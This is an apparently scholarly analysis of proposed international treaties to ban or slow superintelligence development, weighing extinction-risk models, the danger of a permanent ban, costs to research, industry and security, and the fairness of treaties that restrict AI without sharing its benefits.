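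The 91 per cent figure assumes a choice between using AI now and never using it. If people could have the same longer lives after a 39-year delay, at a risk of 1 per cent, it would make no sense to accept a 91 per cent risk to have them sooner. Jones acknowledges that the paper leaves out delay and spending on safety. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Houlden extended the model to pauses, and a correction in August 2025 reported that a pause is best in some cases.

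Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple model, treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology down can increase the total risk of extinction. Their basic model concerns state risk, the danger of being at a particular level of technology, such as one with nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent their use. Moving through a dangerous level faster reduces the time people are exposed to it.

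Suppose that a stage of development carries an extinction risk of 0.5 per cent a year. If humanity takes 100 years to pass through it, the chance of extinction is 39 per cent. If it takes 50 years, the chance falls to 22 per cent. If humanity stays at that stage forever, extinction is eventually certain. The paper cites an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 for the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, so nearly all the risk that matters here comes from human technology.

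Faster development helps only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be, because richer people, who gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, should spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, as pollution often does when countries grow richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

The model assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger, but they might not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that states might fail to coordinate, or that developers might lock in an AI's values before anyone recognised the risk. In the original version of the paper presenting the model, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

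A more serious problem with applying the result to AI is that the result holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Total risk stays limited if dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but speeding it up makes catastrophe certain. AI would fit this example if companies could speed up capabilities by buying more chips while alignment still took years of careful thought. A comment on the original paper, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cites Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AGI, and benefits more from extra computing power.

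The alternative is to advance protective technology ahead of dangerous technology, which researchers call differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Countries could attempt this with a treaty that held back general AI but encouraged vaccines and alignment research, though a ban as broad as MIRI's would also slow some protective research.

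The risk from superintelligence is also largely a transition risk, which comes from taking a particular step. If the step is equally dangerous at any speed, going faster only brings the danger forward, while stopping before the step avoids it. If haste makes the step more dangerous, slowing down reduces the danger. The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), nevertheless concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. Its explanation, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that a slowdown can reduce transition risk, but growth should not stop completely while any state risk remains. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a temporary halt to one technology can still be worthwhile if the extra time makes that technology much safer.

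### A ban that never ended

For someone who cares about future generations, the worst outcome of a treaty would be a permanent ban. Bostrom defined existential risk to include any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. If people need superintelligence to settle other star systems or to end the danger from their own technology, a permanent ban would be such an outcome. At a constant background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity could expect to last only another thousand years, although stars will shine for billions.

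A treaty could become permanent without anyone planning it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares people deciding whether to launch superintelligence with a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. On any given day the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so waiting another day always seems reasonable. The people in charge may also tend to be healthy and some way from old age, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors could be in the same position. An international ban makes permanent delay more likely than a national one does, because if it works, development can't continue anywhere else.

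Even a small chance of permanence could outweigh the safety gained. Suppose that a ban would cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but has a chance q of never ending, and that a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. Ignoring background risk, the ban is worthwhile if:

(1 − q) × 0.99 > 0.90, so q < 9%

If the risk without a ban were 50 per cent, q could be almost as high as 50 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept a considerable chance that the ban would be permanent, while supporters who rely on the 10 per cent figure need to be fairly confident that it would end.

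Supporters of a ban can reply that later generations could repeal it, whereas nobody could reverse extinction. On Bostrom's own figures from 2003, even a ban of ten thousand years would lose only 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future, which is a small harm compared with extinction. But at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would almost certainly die out within those ten thousand years, so the reply works only if people can make the world much safer without superintelligence.

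Another reply is that a permanent ban would be less bad than extinction. People could still live well, cure many diseases with narrower AI and perhaps find other ways to explore space. If this preserved half the value of the future, the limit on q in the example would double to 18 per cent. The one-half figure seems reasonable to anyone who values a good human civilisation for its own sake, but much less reasonable to someone who counts potential lives as Bostrom did in 2003, because an Earth-bound population would be a negligible fraction of the total.

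Neither Bostrom nor the treaty's best-known supporters describe a permanent delay as the likely result. Bostrom gives no probability, but he thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He is more worried about a world with one dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically enhanced scientists. Their supporters' figure of eighty years also implies that the delay would end. Sanders, by contrast, explicitly wants a permanent ban in the United States.

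A treaty is also more likely to become permanent if its enforcement works well. Critics who expect secret projects and better algorithms to defeat a treaty therefore have little reason to fear that it will last forever, while supporters who believe that inspectors could keep control for generations have more reason to worry about permanence and to want a definite way to end the treaty.

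## Costs and dangers of the ban itself

A ban would have drawbacks even if superintelligence offered no benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the controls, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Critics add that a badly designed ban could raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by driving AI development into secret projects or starting a war.

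### Abuse of the treaty's powers

The MIRI draft would have governments gather AI chips at monitored sites, watch training runs and keep track of researchers. A ruler who controls a country's chips can decide who may run AI, and officials who watch a laboratory for illegal research can also report on its politics. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide ban would need a kind of global government, which could become a permanent tyranny.

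Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of tyranny than a ban, because it could leave a handful of people in control of an obedient superintelligence. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among states and making their use transparent.

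This is a good answer to people who want no controls at all, but a weaker one to those who want many companies to develop AI under outside supervision, since that might avoid both a monopoly and a ban. It also assumes that the powers stay narrow. At first inspectors would mainly watch large data centres, and most citizens would never notice. If better algorithms later made home computers dangerous, governments would have to watch those too or let the treaty fail. The danger of abuse therefore grows the longer a ban lasts. The danger also varies by country. China's government already watches its citizens closely, and a treaty would give it an internationally approved reason to question scientists.

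### Freedom of research

Scher and colleagues estimate that the research restrictions would mainly affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. In MIRI's treaty text, each country has an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what they may not study and punishes violations. Anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident can report it through a secure channel. International inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their whereabouts and employment, and place auditors inside former AI companies. The drafters also suggest that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

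Scher and colleagues say they want non-invasive checks and hope for negligible effects outside AI. But a researcher who left the field before the treaty began could be monitored for years without having broken any law, which seems invasive.

National bills can reach further than their sponsors may intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate AI research, so on their own account the bill would outlaw systems now in use. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. A tighter definition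 could solve much of this. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, but the September text never defines that term.

Nuclear secrecy shows that limits on research can last for decades but can also go wrong. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had relied on unclassified sources. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. Secrecy can even give a secret away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

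*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) separates moratoria that soon ended from those that became permanent bans, and puts two halts in biology in the first group. In 1974 scientists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules, which regulators relaxed as the work proved less dangerous than many had feared. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It later exempted about half of the 21 affected projects, and in 2017 it replaced the halt with case-by-case review.

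Both halts covered narrow classes of experiment, and the second only withheld public money. They are good precedents for a short pause followed by review, but they offer little guidance on a ban that would last decades and cover research that companies pay for themselves.

### The American lead and American secrets

A mutual pause could erase much of the United States' lead even if nobody cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have fewer and fewer ideas left to copy.

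If both sides stop AI development but keep adding chips, so that each side's computing power doubles every six months, the gap in capability stays the same. But after two years, a follower that broke the agreement could close that gap in 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. If the follower had as many chips as the leader from the start, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of China or the United States, but the mechanism is plausible wherever chips continue to accumulate.

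The MIRI draft would also let members buy AI chips from one another fairly freely. Washington would therefore lose its export controls on China, one of the main tools it has used to try to stay ahead, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Supporters of a treaty reply that a lead is worth little if it ends in a superintelligence that nobody can control. They are right about the final step to superintelligence, but the lead also brings advantages in cyber defence and ordinary military AI. The narrower ban that Miotti proposes would let competition in those areas continue, so the United States would give up less.

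Inspectors would have to see much of what a data centre does to tell whether it is training a model, and some of them would work for a rival state. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring takes but not this security risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

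Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until there are chips that can reliably report their own use, which would require fewer visits. States could protect more secrets by switching the chips off, but they would then lose the use of existing models.

### Losses to industry and investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to late July, according to Fortune.

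Under a treaty like MIRI's, the owners of this equipment could still run existing models, so it would keep some of its value. Gan assumes that a leading laboratory puts half of its computing power into building more capable models. If the same share applied to everything the four companies bought in 2026, they would have to find new uses for about $360 billion of that equipment. The real figure is probably lower, because they rent much of their capacity to ordinary businesses.

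Share prices could fall by much more, because investors are paying for profits from models that do not exist yet. Part of that fall would reflect forgone growth, so adding the two together would count that part twice. A crash would also do separate damage. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could bring recession and pessimism, and that people who see the economy as a fight over fixed resources are more likely to come into conflict.

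Supporters can answer that the world has managed without AGI until now and that production would continue under a ban, but this would not protect lenders who financed the data centres. Advance notice would help more. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures. This would give companies time to change their plans, but also to train as many models as possible before the limits applied.

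### Chips and ideas that pile up

If a ban stops large training runs but not progress in hardware and methods, developers will have a stock of unused improvements when the ban ends. Researchers call this an overhang. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year ban and 256 times as much after a twenty-year ban.

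Belrose fears a sudden jump because developers make AI safer largely by trial and error. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can correct its faults before the next one arrives and use well-tested models to help check new ones. If capabilities jump, developers have less time to correct faults, and their older models are less useful for checking new ones. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to adapt to the systems in between.

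Better algorithms could matter much more than better chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on computing would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for ten years, they would multiply the 16-fold gain from chips by about 59,000, for a total gain of nearly a million-fold. At 1.5 times a year, the total would be about 900-fold. Neither rate is likely to hold exactly, but a treaty that capped training and left research free would risk a far larger jump than one that also restricted research. Reducing that risk is one benefit of research restrictions, although they limit scientific freedom.

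States could also lift the limits gradually. Belrose doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule, and says that even a gradual release would make computing power grow faster than normal. To clear a ten-year backlog in ten years, the computing power available per dollar would have to double every 15 months instead of every 30. The computing power used to train models has already been growing faster than that, because developers have been buying more chips as well as better ones. Gan notes that it has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A regulator who controlled the size of training runs could keep growth below that pace.

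Extra chips could make development safer. Under the safety-first plan in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for development instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. But competitors racing again after a ban would be tempted to use the extra chips for speed, so how the chips were used would depend on the rules that replaced the ban.

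### What safety researchers could study

Belrose, writing when GPT-4 was the strongest public model, feared that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing better to test. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to examine and mostly worked on theory or toy experiments. She argued that little of that work helped with the models that followed.

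Belrose also argues that safety and capability are almost inseparable. Developers turned raw language models into assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models both better behaved and more useful. Under a ban on capability research, officials would have to approve any similar method, and she expects delays like those in drug regulation.

If a pause began now, safety researchers could study models much stronger than GPT-4, which still have plenty of unsolved problems. A halt would also free chips for their work. In Gan's model of international agreements, moving all capability research into safety raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 55 per cent, which makes learning about 2.2 times as fast. Safety research would therefore still speed up unless the lack of newer models made it less than half as productive.

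Nobody has measured this loss to safety research, but it would probably be small in the first year or two and grow as researchers exhausted what they could learn from today's systems. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers can study AGI, which a long ban would prevent. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they do not want anyone to train the dangerous system. But their draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which could rule out some useful safety experiments. An exception for supervised safety work would reduce the loss.

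### Development moves elsewhere

A ban in only some countries could push the work towards less careful people. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to rent chips abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety to take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the ban would invite investment to get ahead. Companies inside it would look for loopholes, such as building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently.

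In Gan's model, a national rule that sets a monthly ceiling on risk could raise the worldwide chance of a catastrophe, even though it lowers the leading country's own chance of causing one. The ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable. That lets the follower draw level, so two countries have dangerous systems instead of one. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period make it harder for the follower to catch up.

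Exemptions for national security could shift AI development from companies to armed forces. Bostrom fears that this would lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. The shift could also help a small group seize power in its own country.

A worldwide treaty with no military exemption would remove most of these problems, and Bostrom agrees that good verification might prevent militarisation. Secret projects could survive, but they would probably advance more slowly because they would have no paying customers and could not draw openly on other people's research. However, outside safety researchers could not examine them. Miotti's ban carries a greater risk of militarisation than MIRI's because it leaves AI for defence legal, which gives ambitious developers a reason to move into defence work.

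### War through enforcement

A worldwide ban needs some way to stop a country that refuses to comply. Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's demand that states "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and the MIRI draft permits such strikes as a last resort. She expects that the temptation to attack will grow as countries outside the ban advance.

States could also attack by mistake. Suppose that in any year a country has a 1 per cent chance of running a secret project. Intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of such projects, but would also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of innocent countries. The share of alarms that are genuine is then:

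(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

If the agencies cut their false alarms to 0.5 per cent, the share would rise to about 65 per cent. Agencies need time to gather better evidence, and they would have less time as stocks of chips grew. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation requires that the follower have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance, and after 18.9 months it has less than that. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. A treaty meant to last decades would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the number of chips.

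Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning chips and chip factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others plenty of time to respond without force. The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they hope good verification will make up for the shorter warning time. Keeping the chips protects industry but makes a hurried military response more likely.

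Supporters reply that a race could also lead to war. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* cites a 2025 study by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres. Treaty members would at least have inspectors and a council to settle disputes before anyone attacked. A country that never joined would not have agreed to any of this, and would probably treat a strike on its territory as an act of war.

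### Campaigns that backfire

Some of the dangers on Bostrom's list could arise even without an effective ban. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Politicians might pass rules that added a lot of paperwork without improving safety. Campaigning could also persuade governments that AI was a strategic prize, radicalise some activists, or lead companies to unite in their own defence and sideline their safety researchers.

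The 2023 open letter partly tests these fears. Laboratories ignored it and no disaster followed, yet the movement for restraint was much larger three years later. The heads of three leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, so the industry was not united against restraint. But Bostrom's worry about polarisation looks justified. Common Dreams reports that Trump responded to the calls for restraint by describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

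Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do some good. Governments might fund more safety research as an acceptable alternative to a pause, or take preparations for AGI more seriously.

### Costs of any ban, and costs of its design

Bostrom considers a pause by a leading company relatively attractive because it needs no inspectors and ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium brings more bureaucracy and the risk of military exemptions. An international prohibition can remove those exemptions, but it requires the most intrusive enforcement and is the hardest to end if it lasts too long.

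Any ban that works would cost investors money and keep safety researchers from studying stronger systems. Most of the other drawbacks depend on which countries join, how inspectors work, and whether research and chip production continue.

| Cost | What it depends on | Prohibition | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to investors | Unavoidable, but scope and notice affect the size | Large under the MIRI draft, smaller if only superintelligence is illegal | Smaller and spread over time |
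| Loss of the American lead | Which countries join; growth in chips | The lead shrinks in months even if all comply | Little loss if rivals slow equally |
| Leaks of secrets | How inspectors check compliance | Long-term foreign access to data centres | Similar if international; little if each state checks its own firms |
| Research freedom and surveillance | Limits on research; length of the ban | Severe if algorithms are restricted | Mild if rules cover only large models |
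| Unused chips and ideas | Whether research and chipmaking continue; how limits end | Largest after a long ban | Small, because developers keep using new chips |
| Safety research | Unavoidable for work on stronger systems | No access to newer models | Access continues, with more time for each model |
| Displacement | Membership and military exemptions | Strong incentive to move or hide | Weaker incentive |
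| War through enforcement | Warning time; rules on the use of force | A violation may look like a threat to survival | Less reason to strike, but the race continues |

A slowdown has smaller drawbacks than a ban on most rows of the table, but it would still lead to superintelligence, which is why Miotti objects to it. It would lose some of its advantage if it had to bind both the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was keeping to the agreed pace, so inspectors would need much the same access as under a ban. Their job might be harder, because an idle data centre is easier to recognise than one training models slightly too fast.

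## The objection that risk-only treaties are one-sided

A risk-only treaty imposes duties to prevent harm but none to secure or share benefits. Critics who call such a treaty one-sided can mean three things. Some object that drafters who list only dangers have not weighed them against the benefits. Some find the treaty unfair because sick people and poorer countries bear the burden of delay and receive nothing in return. Others doubt that states would have much reason to join a treaty that restricts them without giving them anything.

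### Judgement, fairness and bargaining

Bostrom makes the complaint about judgement by reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that it seems to give clear advice only because people look at some risks and overlook those that precaution creates.

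In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, propose a treaty that would require states to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Under one of its principles, states should accept global risks only where these are "sufficiently justified by global benefits from AI". That rule could still lead to a ban, but the people applying it would have to consider the benefits lost under a ban, which could change the decision if the risk were 10 per cent.

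One concern is fairness to the sick. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compares the resulting deaths to murder. Another concern is fairness between countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call sharing the benefits "a moral and political imperative", because the worst risks threaten everyone equally. In a 2025 GovAI report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that, at the current rate of improvement, 590 million still will in 2030.

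The objection is weaker when made on behalf of poor countries than on behalf of sick people. Dennis and colleagues expect that, without deliberate effort, AI's benefits may go mainly to rich countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. A country that would have received few of the benefits loses less from a delay, and the treaty protects it from a danger it did nothing to create. A cancer patient in a rich country may lose much more from the delay.

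The bargaining objection doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. Dennis and colleagues think that sharing benefits could help states make "mutually-beneficial bargains" that also reduce shared risks. A small example shows why a treaty might need them. Suppose that a working treaty is worth 100 to a small country, and that the country's membership raises the chance that the treaty works from 80 to 81 per cent. If inspections and restrictions cost the country 3, and B is the value of the benefits reserved for members plus the penalties they avoid, joining is worthwhile when:

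0.01 × 100 + B > 3, so B > 2

Without B, the country is better off staying outside the treaty and enjoying the safety that others provide. Many countries could reason this way, although they all want the treaty to succeed. But safety alone could be reason enough for the United States and China to join, because the treaty would collapse if either stayed out. The bargaining objection is therefore strongest for countries with little AI industry, which still matter because smugglers or a secret project could move there.

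### What the MIRI draft protects

Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their MIRI draft treaty on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which declares that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". The MIRI preamble instead has members "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". This wording is about keeping what people already have, whereas the NPT's is about countries gaining something new. Preambles help lawyers interpret a treaty but create no duties. The NPT also has a binding article on peaceful uses, but none of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles makes access to AI's benefits binding.

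Some of the articles protect permitted AI. Research on particular applications would be legal and "encouraged", though the draft provides no money for it. Either the United States or China could veto any exemption for medicine or another safe use. A company that wanted to train a large model for cancer research would have no right to approval, however safe the project was. The draft sets no deadline for a decision and gives no right of appeal.

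Members could trade AI chips, but the council could limit yearly production to replacements for old chips and a "modest expansion" for approved uses. That would favour countries that already own many chips. Exports of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus. A poorer country could therefore rent or buy some computing power but would struggle to build an industry of its own. It would, however, pay nothing towards the regular budget, which council members, initially the United States and China, would fund.

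Even these protections depend on the United States and China, which could amend the treaty together, while other members could only send them recommendations. An appendix on how states might gradually build up to the treaty mentions "pooled resource mechanisms", through which countries could benefit from AI without running their own programmes. Scher and colleagues did not make this idea an article of the treaty.

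The draft's main incentive to join is exclusion. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and the drafters add that members could also stop them from renting chips or using models over the internet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. Exclusion can make B large enough in the example above, which answers the bargaining objection. But it doesn't make the treaty any fairer, because it threatens to take away something countries can buy today, so a country that joins gains safety but no new access to AI.

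Scher and colleagues weigh the drawbacks of limiting AI better in their paper than in the treaty text. They admit that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and argue that the danger justifies this. In the commentary, they also worry about officials who might impose "misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit". But none of the technical body's seven divisions, which would cover matters such as chip tracking and research controls, would have the task of estimating what people would lose because of the limits. The director-general could also tighten limits in an emergency but would have no equivalent power to loosen them.

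Drug regulation shows why this one-sidedness matters. The public blames an official who approves a dangerous drug, but rarely notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that stricter American rules introduced in 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Other economists disputed his estimate, but the incentive he described to withhold approval would be stronger for an AI inspector who feared allowing human extinction.

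The version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives developers slightly firmer rights. Two-thirds of its 15-seat council could approve an exemption, so no single country could block one. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, although it could extend that period. Members could also contribute voluntarily to one another's "beneficial uses of safe AI". But this version lacks the MIRI draft's explicit protection for research on particular applications.

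### Miotti's Article VII and the CIGI convention

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has a one-sentence benefits clause, Article VII, in which each state "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. This legally obliges states to try, but the clause creates no fund and sets no deadline or minimum contribution, so a government could comply just by taking part in talks.

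Members of the NPT make a similar promise to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. They have not done so, and the nuclear powers still hold about 12,000 warheads. The Marshall Islands took three of the nuclear powers to the court in 2014, but the court ruled in 2016 that it had no jurisdiction. A country that felt cheated under Miotti's draft would also be unlikely to get a ruling, because the draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

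Another article in Miotti's draft comes closer to addressing the benefits that a ban would give up. It describes an international agency that would study how to control very powerful AI and ensure that people develop it only "for the benefit of the whole of humanity". But states would only promise to negotiate its creation.

The CIGI proposal puts much more emphasis on benefits. Its overall goal is "beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity", and the first of its three sub-objectives is to realise and share the benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give three reasons why markets alone would not achieve this. Many people cannot afford AI or lack an internet connection, companies have too little incentive to produce public goods such as vaccines, and most of the profit may go to the few who control the best systems. Separate agreements, called protocols, could address each problem.

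The restrictions would also vary with the risk. States would not need common rules for AI with negligible global risk, and developers of AI with manageable risks would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop more dangerous systems, and nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risks until adequate safeguards existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose the joint laboratory mainly to prevent races, but it could also give its members a stake in the most powerful systems the rules allowed.

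This design answers the complaint about judgement well, but its answer on fairness is still a plan. The safety protocol would come early, because the danger may be close and agreement may be easier, while the benefit protocols are only possibilities. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that governments can work on several protocols at once, but a state could sign the safety protocol and never agree to share anything. The climate convention, also a framework with later agreements, is a discouraging example. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first met that target in 2022.

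### How earlier benefits clauses have worked

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Members have partly kept this promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps about 150 countries with radiotherapy, crop breeding, pest control and other uses. Voluntary contributions fund this work, with a target of around €90 million a year, which is small for a programme of that reach.

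Sharing nuclear technology also spread the means to make weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. Many developing countries have complained that these controls deny them what Article IV promised. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT. That weakened the bargain by giving a country outside the treaty a benefit that members had accepted restrictions to get.

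Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar promise about the peaceful uses of biology, but the convention created neither a fund nor an agency to carry it out. Developing countries have long argued that Western export controls break the promise. Western governments reply that the controls prevent weapons, and that ordinary trade and health aid fulfil the promise. In 2022 members set up a working group whose tasks included designing a mechanism for cooperation, but two years later the group had not agreed on one.

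The Chemical Weapons Convention did somewhat better. Its Article XI protects trade and scientific exchange in chemistry for permitted purposes, and the agency that enforces the convention has trained thousands of chemists and officials. In 2023 the agency opened a centre for research and training near The Hague. Members also stopped trading certain chemicals with non-members in 2000, which penalises countries for staying out. The convention now has 193 parties. Members still disagree about whether some national export controls are compatible with Article XI.

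The Montreal Protocol's fund has the best record. Members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing the banned chemicals. Richer members contribute according to the scale used for the United Nations budget, and have paid in more than $4 billion. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. The treaty states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on this support. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both pressed for financial help.

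The Montreal fund worked better than the promises on biology because members knew who owed what, and recipients could refuse to comply if donors did not pay. An AI treaty could copy both features, but no fund could buy a full substitute for superintelligence, whereas the Montreal fund bought full substitutes for the banned chemicals.

### Ways of sharing AI, and their dangers

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways to share AI's benefits. Countries or companies can share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and expertise. They can give people access to finished systems, or they can share the money that AI earns. The report does not specifically discuss a halt, but a treaty like MIRI's would change how attractive each option is.

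Sharing resources would conflict most with a halt. Chips spread over many countries are harder to inspect, and teaching training methods might count as prohibited research. Keeping the chips in monitored data centres and letting other countries use them remotely would be safer. A halt would make this cheaper, because companies would need fewer chips for training and could use the spare ones to run existing models.

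Access to finished systems is easier to control, as long as the models run on their owners' computers, because the owner can block someone who tries to design a weapon. If the owner publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and train it to ignore its safeguards. But published models best protect a country's independence, which Dennis and colleagues list as a reason for sharing. Countries negotiating a treaty would have to decide how much independence to give up for safety.

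Sharing money does not directly spread dangerous capabilities, but there has to be money to share. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to donate profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. They argue that companies will promise more readily before anyone has made such profits. One per cent of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year, far above any company's profit. Under a treaty that halted frontier development, the clause would probably pay nothing.

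Dennis and colleagues also say that sharing may be unnecessary, since leading chatbots are already available in most countries, and that the states with the most advanced AI may not want to share much. Sharing could intensify competition between developers. It could also be used for coercion, because a country that ran its hospitals on a foreign model would find it hard to defy the supplier. They recommend starting with low-risk measures such as internet infrastructure, and discussing more ambitious ones in a dedicated international forum.

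### Should a safety treaty promise benefits at all?

Supporters of a risk-only treaty can reply that a treaty against a hazard may deal with that hazard alone. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for acting early against a dangerous technology, and nobody calls that protocol one-sided for not including a programme for laser surgery. But it bans only lasers designed to blind people, so surgeons could keep using theirs. A ban on superintelligence would block the possible benefits along with the danger, because the same system that might cure diseases might also kill everyone.

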